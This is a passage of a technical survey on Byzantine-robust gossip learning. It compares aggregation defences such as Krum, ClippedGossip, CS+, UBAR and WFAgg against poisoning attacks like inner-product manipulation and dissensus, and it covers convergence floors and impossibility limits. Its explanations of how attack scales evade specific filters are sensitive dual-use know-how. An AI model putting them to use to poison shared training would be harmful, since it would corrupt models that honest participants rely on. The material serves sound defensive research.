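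Krum failed against IPM only at scale 0.5, probably because the nodes start from different random models. Suppose the honest models all have length $L$ and point in unrelated directions. The squared distance between any two of them is then $2L^2$. The average of the 18 honest models has a length of only about $0.24L$ because they largely cancel out. IPM at scale 0.5 therefore sends a vector of length $0.12L$, whose squared distance to each honest model is only about $1.07L^2$. This vector gets the best Krum score, so the node adopts a model close to zero. At scale 100 the vector has length $24L$, and Krum rejects it easily. With a server, where all nodes start from the same model, Krum reached 96% at scale 0.5.

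A single malicious neighbour reduced the accuracy of a node using Krum to 11.6%. Nodes without malicious neighbours still reached 96.1%, so their own use of Krum seems to have stopped the damage from spreading. At scale 0.5, the plain mean did better than the median, Krum and Multi-Krum. The 2019 experiments with a server gave a similar result.

A filter can preserve accuracy without bringing honest nodes' models into agreement, because each node selects different models. Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues measured agreement as the share of the honest models' total squared length that their average accounts for. This share stayed below 60% for Krum and Multi-Krum under almost every attack.

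Nearest-neighbour mixing prepares the models for another rule, such as the median, by replacing each received model with the average of the $n-f$ models nearest to it, itself included. In the example where the attacker sends −200, the four honest values all become 2 and the attacker's becomes −49.25, so the median is the honest average. When the attacker sends −1, the median is 0.5, as in nearest-neighbour averaging. Mixing makes the honest models more alike, which helps against visible attacks, but it also averages the attacker's model into the honest ones when that model is close to them.

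The newest comparison of these filters, by Abed and colleagues in 2026, used nine classes of colon tissue images, 20 nodes with uneven data and 4 attackers. They applied each rule to all 20 updates and gave Krum and the trimmed mean the true number of attackers, which is more information than a node in a sparse network would have.

| Rule | No attack | Noise ($\sigma$ = 0.004) | Reversed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
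| Plain mean | 77.6% | 74.7% | 67.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 76.9% | 75.4% | 67.7% |
| Median | 76.2% | 74.5% | 68.2% |
| Krum | 45.5% | 44.2% | 42.5% |

The trimmed mean and the median gave almost no protection against sign reversal, which is close to IPM at scale 1. The Gaussian noise was too weak for any rule to improve much on plain averaging. Krum lost 32 points even with no attackers, because it selects a single node's update, which represents the others badly when their data differ.

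### Honest neighbours that look like outliers

He and colleagues designed a test in 2022 to show how much these filters can harm learning without an attacker. They built a dumbbell network from two groups of ten honest nodes. Every node exchanged models with all the others in its group, but only one link joined the groups. One group held images of the digits 0 to 4, and the other held 5 to 9.

The trimmed mean, the geometric median and MOZI (an earlier name of UBAR) all stayed at about 50% accuracy. Only one node in each group receives a model from the other group, and that model differs from the rest and is outnumbered nine to one. These rules discard it, so each group learns only its own five digits. Plain averaging and ClippedGossip learned all ten.

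He and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding a second link between the groups raised the spectral gap from 0.0154 to 0.0286, but the three filters remained at 50%. The other remedy was bucketing, in which a node first averages the received models in random pairs so that an unusual honest model stands out less. Bucketing raised the trimmed mean above 50%, but raised the geometric median by only one point and MOZI by almost nothing. With both remedies together, all the rules exceeded 50%.

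Similar data do not fully solve the problem. On CIFAR-10, with the same mix of images at every node, models trained with the trimmed mean or the geometric median reached over 80% accuracy when averaged within one group. Averaging the models across both groups gave an accuracy below 30%, because the groups had converged to incompatible models.

The dumbbell is an extreme case, but a milder version of the problem persists in newer work. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (Li, Bhujel and colleagues, 2026) compares BALANCE, a defence in which each node accepts only the neighbours' models that resemble its own, with the paper's own system, DFL-C, in which all nodes first agree on a common set of updates. In the test, ten nodes classified clothing images, and some of the nodes flipped labels.

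| Data across nodes | BALANCE, average node | BALANCE, worst node | DFL-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 82% | 75% | 89% |
| Moderately skewed | 71% | 57% | 79% |
| Strongly skewed | 55% | 35% | 68% |

The gap grew from 7 to 13 points as the data became more skewed. Without attackers it still grew from 3 to 6 points, so part of it is not due to the attacks. The comparison also favours DFL-C, because a BALANCE node received models from only five neighbours, while DFL-C drew on at least two thirds of the network.

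### Clipping around a node's own model

A node can avoid discarding anyone by limiting every neighbour's pull instead. In ClippedGossip, the rule of He and colleagues, node $i$ computes

$$x_i^{t+1} = \sum_j W_{ij}\Bigl(x_i^{t+1/2} + \mathrm{Clip}\bigl(x_j^{t+1/2}-x_i^{t+1/2},\,\tau_i\bigr)\Bigr), \qquad \mathrm{Clip}(z,\tau)=\min\Bigl(1,\frac{\tau}{\|z\|}\Bigr)z.$$

The node subtracts its own model from each neighbour's model. If the difference is longer than the clipping radius $\tau_i$, the node shortens it to that length and keeps its direction. It then takes the usual weighted average.

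In the example, the honest neighbours differ from the node by −1, 1 and 4, and the attacker's −200 differs by −201. With a radius of 2, the differences are clipped to −1, 1, 2 and −2, which add up to zero, so the node stays at 1. With a radius of 5, they are clipped to −1, 1, 4 and −5, which add up to −1, so the node moves to 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The larger radius leaves the honest 5 unclipped, but it also gives the attacker more influence. If the attacker sends −1 instead, a radius of 5 clips nothing and the result is the plain mean.

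With clipping radius $\tau_i$, Byzantine neighbours with total weight $\delta_i$ can move a node by at most $\delta_i\tau_i$ per round, whatever they send, but the harm still depends on the direction. Suppose a model has a million parameters, the radius is 1 and the attacker has weight 1/5. Noise of length 100 is clipped to length 1 and moves the node by 0.2 in a random direction, almost perpendicular to the gradient. IPM that reverses the latest update, at a very large scale, also moves the node by 0.2, but directly opposite to that update in every round. If an ordinary training step has length 0.1, the attack pushes the node back twice as far as the step moves it forward. The radius would have to be below 0.5 for that node to make progress without help from its neighbours.

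A radius of zero, on the other hand, cuts the node off completely. The theory behind ClippedGossip balances the two errors. Attackers contribute at most $\delta_i\tau_i$. Clipping an honest difference of length $D$ loses at most $D^2/\tau_i$. The two are equal when

$$\tau_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\delta_i}\sum_{j\ \text{honest}} W_{ij}\,\|x_i-x_j\|^2}.$$

The sum includes only the honest neighbours, whose identities are not available to a node. In the example, this radius is $\sqrt{18}\approx 4.2$.

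He and colleagues therefore offer an adaptive substitute. The node takes the nearest models until their weights add up to $1-\delta_{\max}$, then sets the radius to the square root of the weighted sum of their squared distances. In the example, when the attacker sends −200, the node uses the three honest neighbours' models, and the radius is about 1.9. If the attacker sends −1 instead, that value replaces the honest 5 among the nearest models, and the radius falls to 1.1. An attacker who stays close can thus slow the exchange among honest nodes.

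The printed definition covers only neighbours, but the node should also count its own weight. On the torus, the four neighbours' weights add up to exactly 4/5, so a node that left out its own weight would include the attacker's distance. The radius would then be about 90, and the message −200 would move the node to −16.

In 2022, He and colleagues tested ClippedGossip on handwritten digits, with different data at different nodes. They used two networks, a small world made from a ring of 10 honest nodes with a few randomly rewired links, and a torus of 9 honest nodes. Each network had two attackers, linked to randomly chosen honest nodes. The spectral gap was 0.084 for the small world and 0.131 for the torus. The clipping radius was 1 by default.

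ClippedGossip had the best accuracy on both networks under every attack, including IPM and ALIE, and the geometric median came second. Each setting ran only once, and the experiment's description omits the attack scale for IPM. The missing scale matters less for ClippedGossip than it would for Krum, because clipping treats all scales beyond the radius alike, but the comparison with the other rules depends on it. In a separate test with one attacker in each half of a dumbbell network, clipping radii from 0.1 to 10 gave similar accuracy, but this test did not include IPM.

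ClippedGossip also kept working in a setting that violates the usual requirement of an honest majority. Five honest nodes formed a ring, and each had two Byzantine neighbours, except one that had three. That node had more Byzantine neighbours than honest ones, which was enough to ruin training with the trimmed mean and the geometric median. ClippedGossip still worked with a radius of 0.1. With so small a radius, each node learned mostly from its own data, which was enough because all five had similar images. The result is good evidence that clipping limits harm, but it gives little evidence about whether the nodes still learned from each other.

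A stronger attack did break ClippedGossip, which was originally called self-centred clipping. In 2023, Raynal and colleagues used it to drive every honest user's model to all zeros, with 9.8% accuracy. Clipping limits how fast such an attack moves the models, but not where they end up. An attacker linked to every honest node can push them all in the same direction, so they stay close together and no honest neighbour pulls them back. With a fixed clipping radius of 1 and a weight of 1/5, a model of norm 50 could reach zero in 250 rounds if training did not counteract the attack. Shrinking the radius as the honest nodes' models get closer would slow the attack considerably.

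Later rules choose the clipping radius or the neighbours differently. A remove-then-clip rule discards the models farthest from the node's own before it clips the rest. This stops the most extreme models from having any effect, but it can again discard an honest neighbour with unusual data.

CS+, which Gaucher and colleagues proposed in their 2025 paper on gossip, sets the radius from the received models alone. Let $b$ be the largest Byzantine weight the node is set to tolerate. The node lowers the radius until neighbours with a total weight of $2b$ are at or beyond it. Attackers can make up at most half of that weight, so the rest belongs to honest neighbours at least as far away as the radius. The attackers therefore can't push the radius above the disagreement among honest nodes, and the radius falls to zero once those nodes agree.

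In the example, with $b$ = 1/5, the two farthest neighbours, the honest one at 5 and the attacker, set the radius. Whether the attacker sends −1 or −200, the two neighbours' clipped differences from the node's value cancel, so the node stays at 1. The drawback is that CS+ clips honest neighbours even when nobody attacks.

### Testing received models on local data

Distance is only a proxy for quality, and a node has data on which to measure quality directly. The rule called UBAR, by Guo and colleagues, does this in two stages. In the first, node $i$ keeps the fraction $\rho_i$ of its neighbours whose models are closest to its own. In the second, it computes the loss of each remaining model on the batch of examples it has just drawn for training. It keeps those whose loss is no higher than that of its own model and averages them into $R_i$. The update is

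$$x_i^{t+1} = \alpha\, x_i^t + (1-\alpha)\,R_i - \eta\, g_i(x_i^t).$$

If no model passes the loss test, the node uses the one with the lowest loss.

In the example, suppose $\rho_i$ is 3/4. When the attacker sends −200, the node keeps 0, 2 and 5, and when it sends −1, the node keeps −1, 0 and 2. The node's data fit the value 2 best, so in both cases 2 is the only kept model that beats the node's own. With $\alpha$ = 1/2, the node moves to 1.5 either way.

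The distance stage mainly saves time, because computing a loss takes longer than computing a distance. The two stages also cover each other's weaknesses. A model that reverses the whole honest average at a small scale can be close to the node's own, but it classifies badly and fails the loss test. If an attacker reverses only the latest update at a small scale, the model is just slightly worse than the honest ones, so it might pass but does little harm.

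In experiments with 30 honest nodes, Guo and colleagues linked each pair of nodes with probability 0.4 and added attackers until they made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the network. They reported the accuracy of the worst honest node on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

| Attack | UBAR | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Random Gaussian models | Trained successfully at all three shares | Median, BRIDGE and Bulyan did not converge everywhere on CIFAR-10; Krum failed at 50% |
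| Own model with its sign flipped | Matched training without attackers | All failed at 50% |
| Attack designed against distance tests | Trained successfully at all three shares | All failed at 50%; median and BRIDGE failed on CIFAR-10 at 10% |

Bulyan, another rule in the table, selects models by applying Krum repeatedly and then averages the values nearest the median. The sign flip resembles whole-model IPM at scale 1, but the experiments did not include IPM itself. Not every failure in the table is due to the attacks. Even without attackers, the median and BRIDGE failed when the probability of a link rose to 0.6, and Krum and BRIDGE converged poorly on CIFAR-10.

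UBAR took 0.55 seconds per round to combine the models, compared with 0.43 for BRIDGE, 4.36 for Krum and 16.22 for Bulyan. The training step took about 0.05 seconds, so even BRIDGE, the fastest of the four, took several times as long as training.

MOZI's weak point is its assumption that all nodes have similar data. A node that has only seen the digits 0 to 4 rejects models trained on the other digits because they do badly on its own examples. This happened on the dumbbell, where MOZI stayed at 50% even with bucketing. Each node also needs the value of $\rho_i$. Guo and colleagues suggest that a node without this value assume it has a single honest neighbour, which is safe but limits cooperation to one model.

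The newest defence of this type is FedSharp (November 2026), which Sinha and colleagues tested on their noisy ring of 100 nodes. Each node stores 66 models, and at least 33 of them are honest wherever the 33 attackers are in the ring. The node screens the models, ranks them by loss, and averages the best 33.

The screen targets the attack that loss tests miss, a large change to a single parameter. The node computes each model's deviation $v$ from the coordinate-wise median and then the peak ratio

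$$R = \frac{\sqrt d\,\max_p |v_p|}{\|v\|},$$

which compares the largest entry with a typical one. If the deviation spreads over all parameters like Gaussian noise, $R$ is about $\sqrt{2\ln d}$. For the network used on handwritten digits, which had about 90,000 parameters, this is 4.8. If the whole deviation sits in one parameter, $R$ is $\sqrt d$, or about 300. FedSharp rejects models above 11.9.

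Gaussian noise passes this screen easily, and so would IPM, whose deviation is spread over the whole model. Only the loss ranking can remove these attackers. It removed the Gaussian attackers, but Sinha and colleagues did not test it against IPM.

| Data and attack | FedSharp | Basil |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, even data, Gaussian noise | 94.8% | 29.4% |
| Digits, skewed data, Gaussian noise | 93.5% | 35.0% |

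The comparison makes FedSharp look like a stronger defence against attackers than it is, because noise on the links, not the attackers, caused Basil's drop in accuracy. Under the attack on a single parameter, FedSharp reached 94.9% accuracy with even data and 93.8% with skewed data, and the attackers' share of the average was about 2%. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy ranged from 32.8% to 48.8% across the settings, compared with 10.0% to 30.5% for Basil.

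The results come from a single run. Each node in the "ring" sends its model to 66 others, whereas a node on an ordinary ring would have only one or two models to rank. The network carries 6,600 models per round, two thirds as many as if every node sent its model to every other node.

### Combining several tests

Small-scale IPM can pass a test of distance, and Gaussian noise can pass a test of direction. WFAgg, by Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues, therefore runs three filters on the received models:

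- The distance filter keeps the $K-f-1$ models closest to the coordinate-wise median, where $K$ is the number of received models and $f$ the number of attackers the node expects.
- The direction filter keeps the $K-f-1$ models with the smallest angle to that median.
- The time filter compares how much each neighbour's model has changed since the last round with that neighbour's own recent history, and it accepts changes within one standard deviation of the average.

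The first two filters have weight 0.4 each and the third has 0.2. A model counts only if at least two filters accept it. The node then gives weight 0.2 to its own model and 0.8 to the weighted average of the accepted ones. The time filter cannot work alone, because an attacker who sends similar messages every round would pass it. It also has no history in the first three rounds and accepts nothing, so a model then has to pass both of the other filters.

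In the 2024 tests, nodes with two malicious neighbours reached 94.9% under Gaussian noise, 95.2% under IPM at scale 0.5 and 94.8% under IPM at scale 100, compared with 95.3% without an attack. None of the six rules in the earlier table withstood all three attacks. The distance filter alone came close, with 94.8%, 93.6% and 93.7%, but the direction filter alone fell to 14.2% under noise. A WFAgg version built from Multi-Krum and clustering reached only 56.8% under noise, so the quality of the individual filters matters as well as their number.

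These results are good, but the test conditions were easy. All nodes had the same mix of digits, training lasted ten rounds, and each node was configured for two attackers, the most any node had. With eight received models, each of the first two filters rejects three, so at least one honest model is rejected even when both attackers are caught. On a torus, with four received models and one expected attacker, the filters would keep two. With skewed data, the rejected models would probably be the ones the node most needs. The attackers used only two scales, and nobody searched for a scale that passes two of the three filters.

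PoCQ, the 2026 defence by Abed and colleagues, combines the length and direction tests with a public record. All nodes share one global model, so PoCQ doesn't use gossip averaging. Each node first publishes a hash of its update, a short fingerprint that fixes the content without revealing it. The node then shows the update to four to six assigned peers, who test it and publish their votes with the measurements behind them. Other nodes can recompute these measurements and expose a peer that votes dishonestly.

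The tissue-image experiment gave PoCQ a clear advantage against reversed signs and a small one against noise.

| Attack, uneven data | Plain mean | PoCQ | Poisoned updates excluded by PoCQ | Honest updates excluded by PoCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 77.6% | – | 0.5% |
| Noise ($\sigma$ = 0.004) | 74.7% | 76.8% | 93% | 0.3% |
| Reversed sign | 67.9% | 77.2% | 91% | 0% |
| A Little Is Enough | 77.0% | 76.7% | 0% | 0.1% |

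PoCQ missed every update crafted with A Little Is Enough. These updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.69 with the median update, compared with 0.23 for honest ones, so they looked more typical than the honest updates. With 4 attackers, they did little damage.

Abed and colleagues did not test IPM, but PoCQ's design should make the attack difficult. Every node commits to its update before it sees the others, so attackers cannot compute the current honest average and have to guess it from the previous round. In the standard attack, they also all send the same vector. PoCQ treats an exact copy of another node's update as proof of cheating and permanently expels the sender, so the attackers would have to vary their messages a little. A reversed average also points against the median update at any scale, so the direction test should reject it as long as most of the updates a peer compares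 are honest.

These protections need a shared ledger and a common model. In gossip averaging, each node holds a different model and sees only its neighbours' messages, so it would have to run the tests alone on a few models. The whole protocol made a training round about 8% longer, mostly because of signature checks.

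## What limits convergence when attackers are present

Every aggregation rule lets some of the attackers' influence through in each round, so training with attackers tends to end near a good model without reaching it.

Without attackers, and with a learning rate that falls over time, the gradient of the average honest loss shrinks towards zero, where no small change to the model lowers the loss further. With attackers, the gradient stops shrinking at some positive length, called the floor. Papers describe this as convergence to a neighbourhood of a stationary point (a model where the gradient is zero). A higher floor is one of three kinds of harm that the theory measures separately.

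| Harm | What happens | Quantity in the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Slower progress | Training needs more rounds to reach the same loss | Number of rounds $T$ |
| Higher floor | The loss stops improving at a worse level | Squared gradient length that remains |
| Loss of agreement | Honest nodes end up with different models | Consensus distance |

No algorithm can avoid an error floor if honest nodes may hold very different data. Suppose five nodes have losses $\tfrac12(x-a)^2$, with $a = 0$ for four of them and $a = 10$ for the fifth. If the fifth node is honest, the best model is 2. If it is an attacker pretending to have unusual data, the best model is 0. The messages are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can tell them apart. Always returning 0 leaves a gradient of length 2 in the first case, and any value between 0 and 2 is wrong in both.

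### Where the floor comes from

He and colleagues proved two theorems about ClippedGossip, the rule that limits how far any neighbour can pull a node. The first covers a single exchange of models without training. Write $\delta$ for the largest Byzantine weight at any honest node, $\gamma$ for the spectral gap of the honest nodes, and $\rho^2$ for the consensus distance before the exchange. With the right clipping radius, the average squared distance from the old honest mean afterwards is at most

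$$\bigl(1-\gamma+c\sqrt{\delta}\,\bigr)^2\rho^2,$$

and the squared shift of the mean is at most $c^2\delta\rho^2$, where $c$ is a constant. Mixing brings the models closer by a fraction $\gamma$, and the attackers undo up to $c\sqrt\delta$ of this. The exchange is certain to help only if $c\sqrt\delta < \gamma$. If the honest nodes already agree, $\rho$ is zero and the attackers cannot move them at all.

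The second theorem adds training. Averaged over the rounds, the squared gradient length at the honest mean falls to a floor of order

$$\frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{\gamma^2},$$

where $\zeta^2$ is the heterogeneity of the honest nodes' data. A rough calculation, leaving out constants, shows where each factor comes from:

1. In each round, training on different data pulls the honest models apart by about $\eta\zeta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Averaging removes a fraction $\gamma$ of their distance, so the distance settles at about $\eta\zeta/\gamma$.
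2. The attackers can shift the honest mean by about $\sqrt\delta$ times that distance in each round, which is $\sqrt\delta\,\eta\zeta/\gamma$.
3. Training moves the mean by $\eta$ times the gradient length. Progress stops when the two movements are equal, at a gradient length of $\sqrt\delta\,\zeta/\gamma$. Squaring this gives the floor.

The learning rate cancels, so lowering it doesn't lower the floor. Better connections help more than fewer attackers do, because doubling the spectral gap $\gamma$ cuts the floor to a quarter, while halving the Byzantine weight only halves it. Adding a second link to He and colleagues' dumbbell network almost doubled the gap, which would lower the floor by a factor of about 3.4. On a complete graph $\gamma$ is 1, and the floor has the same order as in training with a server.

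The theorem also covers the other two harms. According to the bound in the appendix, the number of rounds needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the floor grows as

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Bigl(\frac1n+\frac{\delta}{\gamma^2}\Bigr),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in one node's gradient and $n$ is the number of honest nodes. Without attackers, twice as many nodes need half as many rounds, because averaging cancels more of the noise. The attackers' term doesn't shrink as honest nodes join. With 100 honest nodes, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the bracket is 0.05 instead of 0.01, so training takes about five times as long. Disagreement is only temporary in this theory. The consensus distance falls in proportion to $\zeta^2/(\gamma^2 T)$, because the learning rate falls and each round pulls the models apart less.

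The guarantee is far weaker than it looks from the short formula. The floor has a constant factor of 32,000, and the proof requires $\delta \le \gamma^2/10{,}240$. At that limit, the floor is about 3.1 times $\zeta^2$. The three nodes in the line from the start would do better than this guarantee by ignoring one another, because each would settle on its own best value and the average squared gradient length would be 24, exactly $\zeta^2$. He et al. write that ClippedGossip is provably robust at a gap of 0.35 with 10% attackers, but even the bound for a single exchange requires $\delta < \gamma^2/32$, which allows a Byzantine weight of only about 0.4% at that gap. They point out that a more careful proof would give better constants.

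The experiments by He et al. support the form of the bound better than its size. In one test, four honest nodes held the numbers 0, 0, 200 and 200, and two attackers next to the middle nodes used the dissensus attack. The test varied $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.5 and the gap $\gamma$ from about 0.03 down to almost zero. ClippedGossip's final error rose almost linearly with $\delta/\gamma^2$, and neither $\delta$ nor $\gamma$ alone explained it. The error stayed small below a certain ratio, even though every ratio tested was more than 1,700 times the proven limit. However, the attack was mild enough that it would slow plain averaging by only 5%, so slow mixing probably caused much of the error at the smallest gaps.

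Another test showed a lasting loss of agreement. Up to three dissensus attackers were placed beside the link joining the two groups of a dumbbell network with 11 honest nodes, and the weights were adjusted to keep the gap constant. Accuracy dropped markedly as $\delta$ grew. At the largest values of $\delta$, the average of all honest models did worse than the average within either group, because the two groups had settled on incompatible models.

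### Why momentum helps

Some attacks hide in the random differences between honest gradients. IPM against the median works this way, and so does A Little Is Enough. Local momentum shrinks these differences before the nodes exchange anything. Each honest node keeps a running average of its own gradients,

$$m_i^{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,m_i^t + \alpha\,g_i(x_i^t),$$

and uses $m_i$ instead of the latest gradient in its training step.

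If the noise is independent between rounds, the variance of the running average is $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$ times that of a single gradient. With the common setting $\alpha = 0.1$, the standard deviation falls by a factor of about 4.4. In the earlier calculation with 12 attackers among 25 workers and bell-shaped noise, the attackers could reverse the median whenever the true gradient was below $1.67\sigma$. With momentum, they can do so only when it is below $0.38\sigma$.

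If a node applied momentum only after combining the models, the attackers could still exploit the full noise during combination. Applying momentum before the exchange also lets the honest signal add up over many rounds, just as a steady attack does.

A long memory adds error because it includes gradients computed on older models. He and colleagues balance this error against gradient noise by setting $\alpha$ proportional to the learning rate, so the memory lengthens as the model changes more slowly. Momentum does not reduce heterogeneity, because averaging over time does not remove a lasting difference between two nodes' data. The error floor therefore contains $\zeta^2$ but not $\sigma^2$.

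### One attacker between two groups

He and colleagues also proved that, depending on its position in the network, a single attacker can make agreement impossible for every algorithm. One example is a dumbbell network with two groups of $n$ honest nodes, A and B, and an attacker with one link into each group. With ten honest nodes per group, the attacker controls 2 of the network's 93 links.

All nodes in A hold the number 0 and have two routes to the outside. Messages on one route look as if they come from a group that holds 0, and messages on the other as if they come from a group that holds 1. Two situations would produce exactly this:

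- The group holding 0 is real, and the attacker has invented the group holding 1. The honest average is 0.
- The group holding 1 is real, and the attacker has invented the group holding 0. The honest average is 0.5.

The nodes in A have to give the same answer in both situations, so they are wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. The attacker only has to imitate a group of honest nodes plausibly, which doesn't require extreme values. The error stays the same in larger groups, even though the attacker's share of the links shrinks.

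This agrees with the ratio $\delta/\gamma^2$. With ten nodes per group, the Byzantine weight $\delta$ at the node next to the attacker is about 1/12 and the gap $\gamma$ is about 0.015, so the ratio is several hundred. Even this small weight is dangerous because the connection between the groups is so narrow.

### The breakdown limit

Gaucher and colleagues gave a much sharper limit in their 2025 paper on gossip. In their framework, a node computes its differences from its neighbours, $z_j = x_i - x_j$, combines them with a rule $F$, and moves by $-\eta F$, where $\eta$ is now the size of the averaging step. Let $\omega_j$ be the weight of neighbour $j$ and $b$ the largest Byzantine weight around any honest node. If every link has weight 1, $b$ is simply a number of neighbours. The rule $F$ is a $(b,\rho)$-robust summation if

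$$\Bigl\|F-\sum_{j\in S}\omega_j z_j\Bigr\|^2\;\le\;\rho\,b\sum_{j\in S}\omega_j\|z_j\|^2$$

for every set $S$ of neighbours that leaves out a total weight of at most $b$. One of these sets consists of the honest neighbours. The definition therefore requires $F$ to come close to the honest sum without knowing who is honest, with an error that shrinks as the honest models get closer.

In the earlier example of a torus node whose attacker sends −200, the differences are 1, −1, −4 and 201, and the three honest ones add up to −4. The clipping rule CS+ shortens the 201 to 4 and returns the new sum, 0. The squared error is 16, which is within the 2 × 18 = 36 that the definition allows for $b = 1$ and $\rho = 2$, where 18 is the sum of the squared honest differences.

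The other quantity is the algebraic connectivity $\mu_2$ of the honest network. To find it, write a matrix with each node's number of honest neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each link, and take its smallest eigenvalue above zero. In each round, plain averaging multiplies the most stubborn disagreement by $1-\eta\mu_2$. Gaucher and colleagues proved that a round of robust gossip brings honest models closer to their original mean, on average, if $2\rho b < \mu_2$. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee this from $b$ and $\mu_2$ alone unless

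$$2b<\mu_2 .$$

The proof of the second statement uses three groups of $m$ nodes. Each node is linked to every other node in its group and to $k$ nodes in each of the other two groups. One group is Byzantine, but the honest nodes don't know which. The honest network has $\mu_2 = 2k$, and each honest node has $b = k$ Byzantine neighbours, so the example is exactly at the limit.

Suppose the first group holds $x$ and receives $x$ from one of the other groups and $y$ from the other. The group sending $y$ could be Byzantine, in which case all honest nodes already agree and a robust algorithm must not change their values. So the first group has to stay at $x$. Now suppose the first two groups are honest and hold $x$ and $y$, while the third sends each of them that group's own value. By the same argument, neither can change its value, so they never agree. This holds for groups of any size, so a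 node may have a thousand honest neighbours in its own group and still be unable to reach agreement with the other honest group.

On a complete graph, $\mu_2$ equals the number of honest nodes and $b$ the number of attackers. The condition then requires more than twice as many honest nodes as attackers, so attackers must make up less than a third of the network. With a server, the limit can be as high as one half. The limit is lower without a server because attackers can send different messages to different neighbours, an ability the proof depends on.

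The value of $\rho$ determines how close a rule comes to the limit.

| Rule | $\rho$ | Condition | Attackers on a complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping with a radius that requires knowing who is honest | 1 | $2b<\mu_2$ | Under 1/3 |
| CS+ | 2 | $4b<\mu_2$ | Under 1/5 |
| Nearest-neighbour averaging | 4 | $8b<\mu_2$ | Under 1/9 |
| ClippedGossip with its theoretical radius | 4 | $8b<\mu_2$ | Under 1/9 |

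Whether a practical rule can reach $\rho = 1$ is an open question. Attackers can also stall training by sending nothing, if honest nodes wait for every message. A node can avoid this by proceeding once the missing messages have a total weight of at most $b$, but doing so doubles $\rho$. For CS+, the doubling lowers the limit on a complete graph from a fifth to a ninth.

Even a few attackers can put a sparse network outside these conditions. On the 16-node torus with one attacker, the honest nodes have $\mu_2 \approx 1.66$, below $2b = 2$. Training there may still succeed, because the theorem shows only that there is some network with these values of $b$ and $\mu_2$ on which every algorithm fails. Other networks with the same values may do better. Gaucher and colleagues point out that other properties of a network might give better guarantees.

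### Agreement and accuracy pull apart

A single robust exchange brings the honest models closer to the original mean, but repeating it may not. Each exchange moves the mean a little, and the movements can add up. With $r = 2\rho b/\mu_2$ and $\gamma$ now defined as $\mu_2$ divided by the largest eigenvalue, the nodes end in perfect agreement at a squared distance of up to

$$\frac{4r}{\gamma(1-r)^2}$$

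times the initial consensus distance from the original mean. With $r = 0.25$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ this factor is about 3.6, so in the worst case the nodes could agree on a model further from the mean than they were before.

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, had already found this conflict by comparing two ways of setting the clipping radius. If the whole network uses one radius, chosen by a suitable rule, the total error never increases, but agreement is not guaranteed. For example, suppose one honest node holds 1, all the others hold 0, and the attackers control more links than that node has honest neighbours. The attackers all send 0. The network has to clip at least as many links as the attackers control, and these include every link with a non-zero difference, so the radius falls to zero and no node changes its value. A shared radius also requires coordination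 across the network.

If each node sets its own radius, as in CS+, the honest nodes eventually agree. Their distance from one another falls by a constant fraction per round as long as the largest number of Byzantine neighbours, divided by the largest eigenvalue, stays below $\gamma^2/4$. The tradeoff is that they may agree on a biased value. The analysis covers only averaging, not training.

The 2025 paper extends the conflict to training. Many exchanges between training steps give a floor of order $r\zeta^2/(\gamma(1-r)^2)$ but require more messages. If $r$ starts at 1/2 and better links double $\mu_2$ without changing $b$ or the largest eigenvalue, $r$ falls to 1/4, $\gamma$ doubles, and the floor falls ninefold. With a single exchange per step, the bound is of order $\zeta^2/(\gamma^2(1-r)^2)$, which doesn't vanish even without attackers.

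### Testing near the limit

Gaucher and colleagues tested the limit on a "two worlds" network with two groups of 13 honest nodes. Each node is linked to everyone in its own group and to eight nodes in the other. The connectivity $\mu_2$ is 16, so in theory no algorithm can guarantee success once each honest node has eight Byzantine neighbours. They varied the number of Byzantine neighbours from 1 to 11 and trained on handwritten digits for 300 rounds, using momentum with every rule.

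The attacks were IPM, A Little Is Enough, dissensus and spectral heterogeneity. Spectral heterogeneity exploits the disagreement that averaging removes most slowly, which is usually the difference between the two halves of the network with the weakest connection between them. The attackers calculate how far apart the halves are, then push them further apart.

The spectral heterogeneity attack damaged ClippedGossip, nearest-neighbour averaging and iterative outlier scissors more than dissensus or A Little Is Enough did, while CS+ held up well. Gaucher and colleagues don't rank inner-product manipulation in their written comparison. They conclude that the theory predicts the correct order of the rules and that nearest-neighbour averaging fails before the limit of 8. The guarantees are consistent with this, covering fewer than four Byzantine neighbours for CS+ and fewer than two for nearest-neighbour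 averaging.

The training results come from a single run of each setting. The network is dense, with each node linked to 20 of the 25 other honest nodes, so the experiment gives little evidence about rings or small tori. In a longer test on CIFAR-10 images, with fewer attackers than the limit, the network-specific attacks affected the training loss but not always the test accuracy. A higher loss floor therefore does not necessarily mean a less accurate model.

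### What the bounds mean for IPM and noise

The theorems allow attackers to send anything, so they cover IPM at any scale and Gaussian noise of any size, but they don't show how close either attack comes to the worst case. The impossibility proofs use a different strategy, in which attackers imitate honest nodes and send each group messages that agree with its own.

Gaucher and colleagues offer a useful way to tell the two attacks apart in their 2026 paper on inexact gradients, which deals with training through a server. They treat every attack as an error in the gradient and split its squared length into two parts,

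$$\|\text{error}\|^2\le \text{fixed part}+\alpha\,\|\nabla F\|^2 .$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number unrelated to momentum. The fixed part creates a floor. The proportional part shrinks with the gradient, so if $\alpha < 1$, it only slows training.

If the honest gradients are exact, IPM against a plain mean causes an error purely proportional to the gradient, equal to $\delta(1+\varepsilon)$ times it. The proportional coefficient $\alpha$ reaches 1 at the attack scale where the mean changes sign. Below that scale, training still reaches the minimum, but more slowly. Added Gaussian noise instead causes a purely fixed error, which does not shrink with the gradient.

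With a robust rule, IPM can also produce a floor, because the rule confuses attackers with honest nodes that have unusual data. Gaussian noise should do less harm here. Suppose the noise gets through a clipping rule with the same length as a steady push, $\sqrt\delta\,\eta\zeta/\gamma$, but in a new random direction every round. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature $h$, the same calculation as for plain averaging gives a squared gradient length of about

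$$\frac{\eta h}{2}\cdot\frac{\delta\zeta^2}{\gamma^2}.$$

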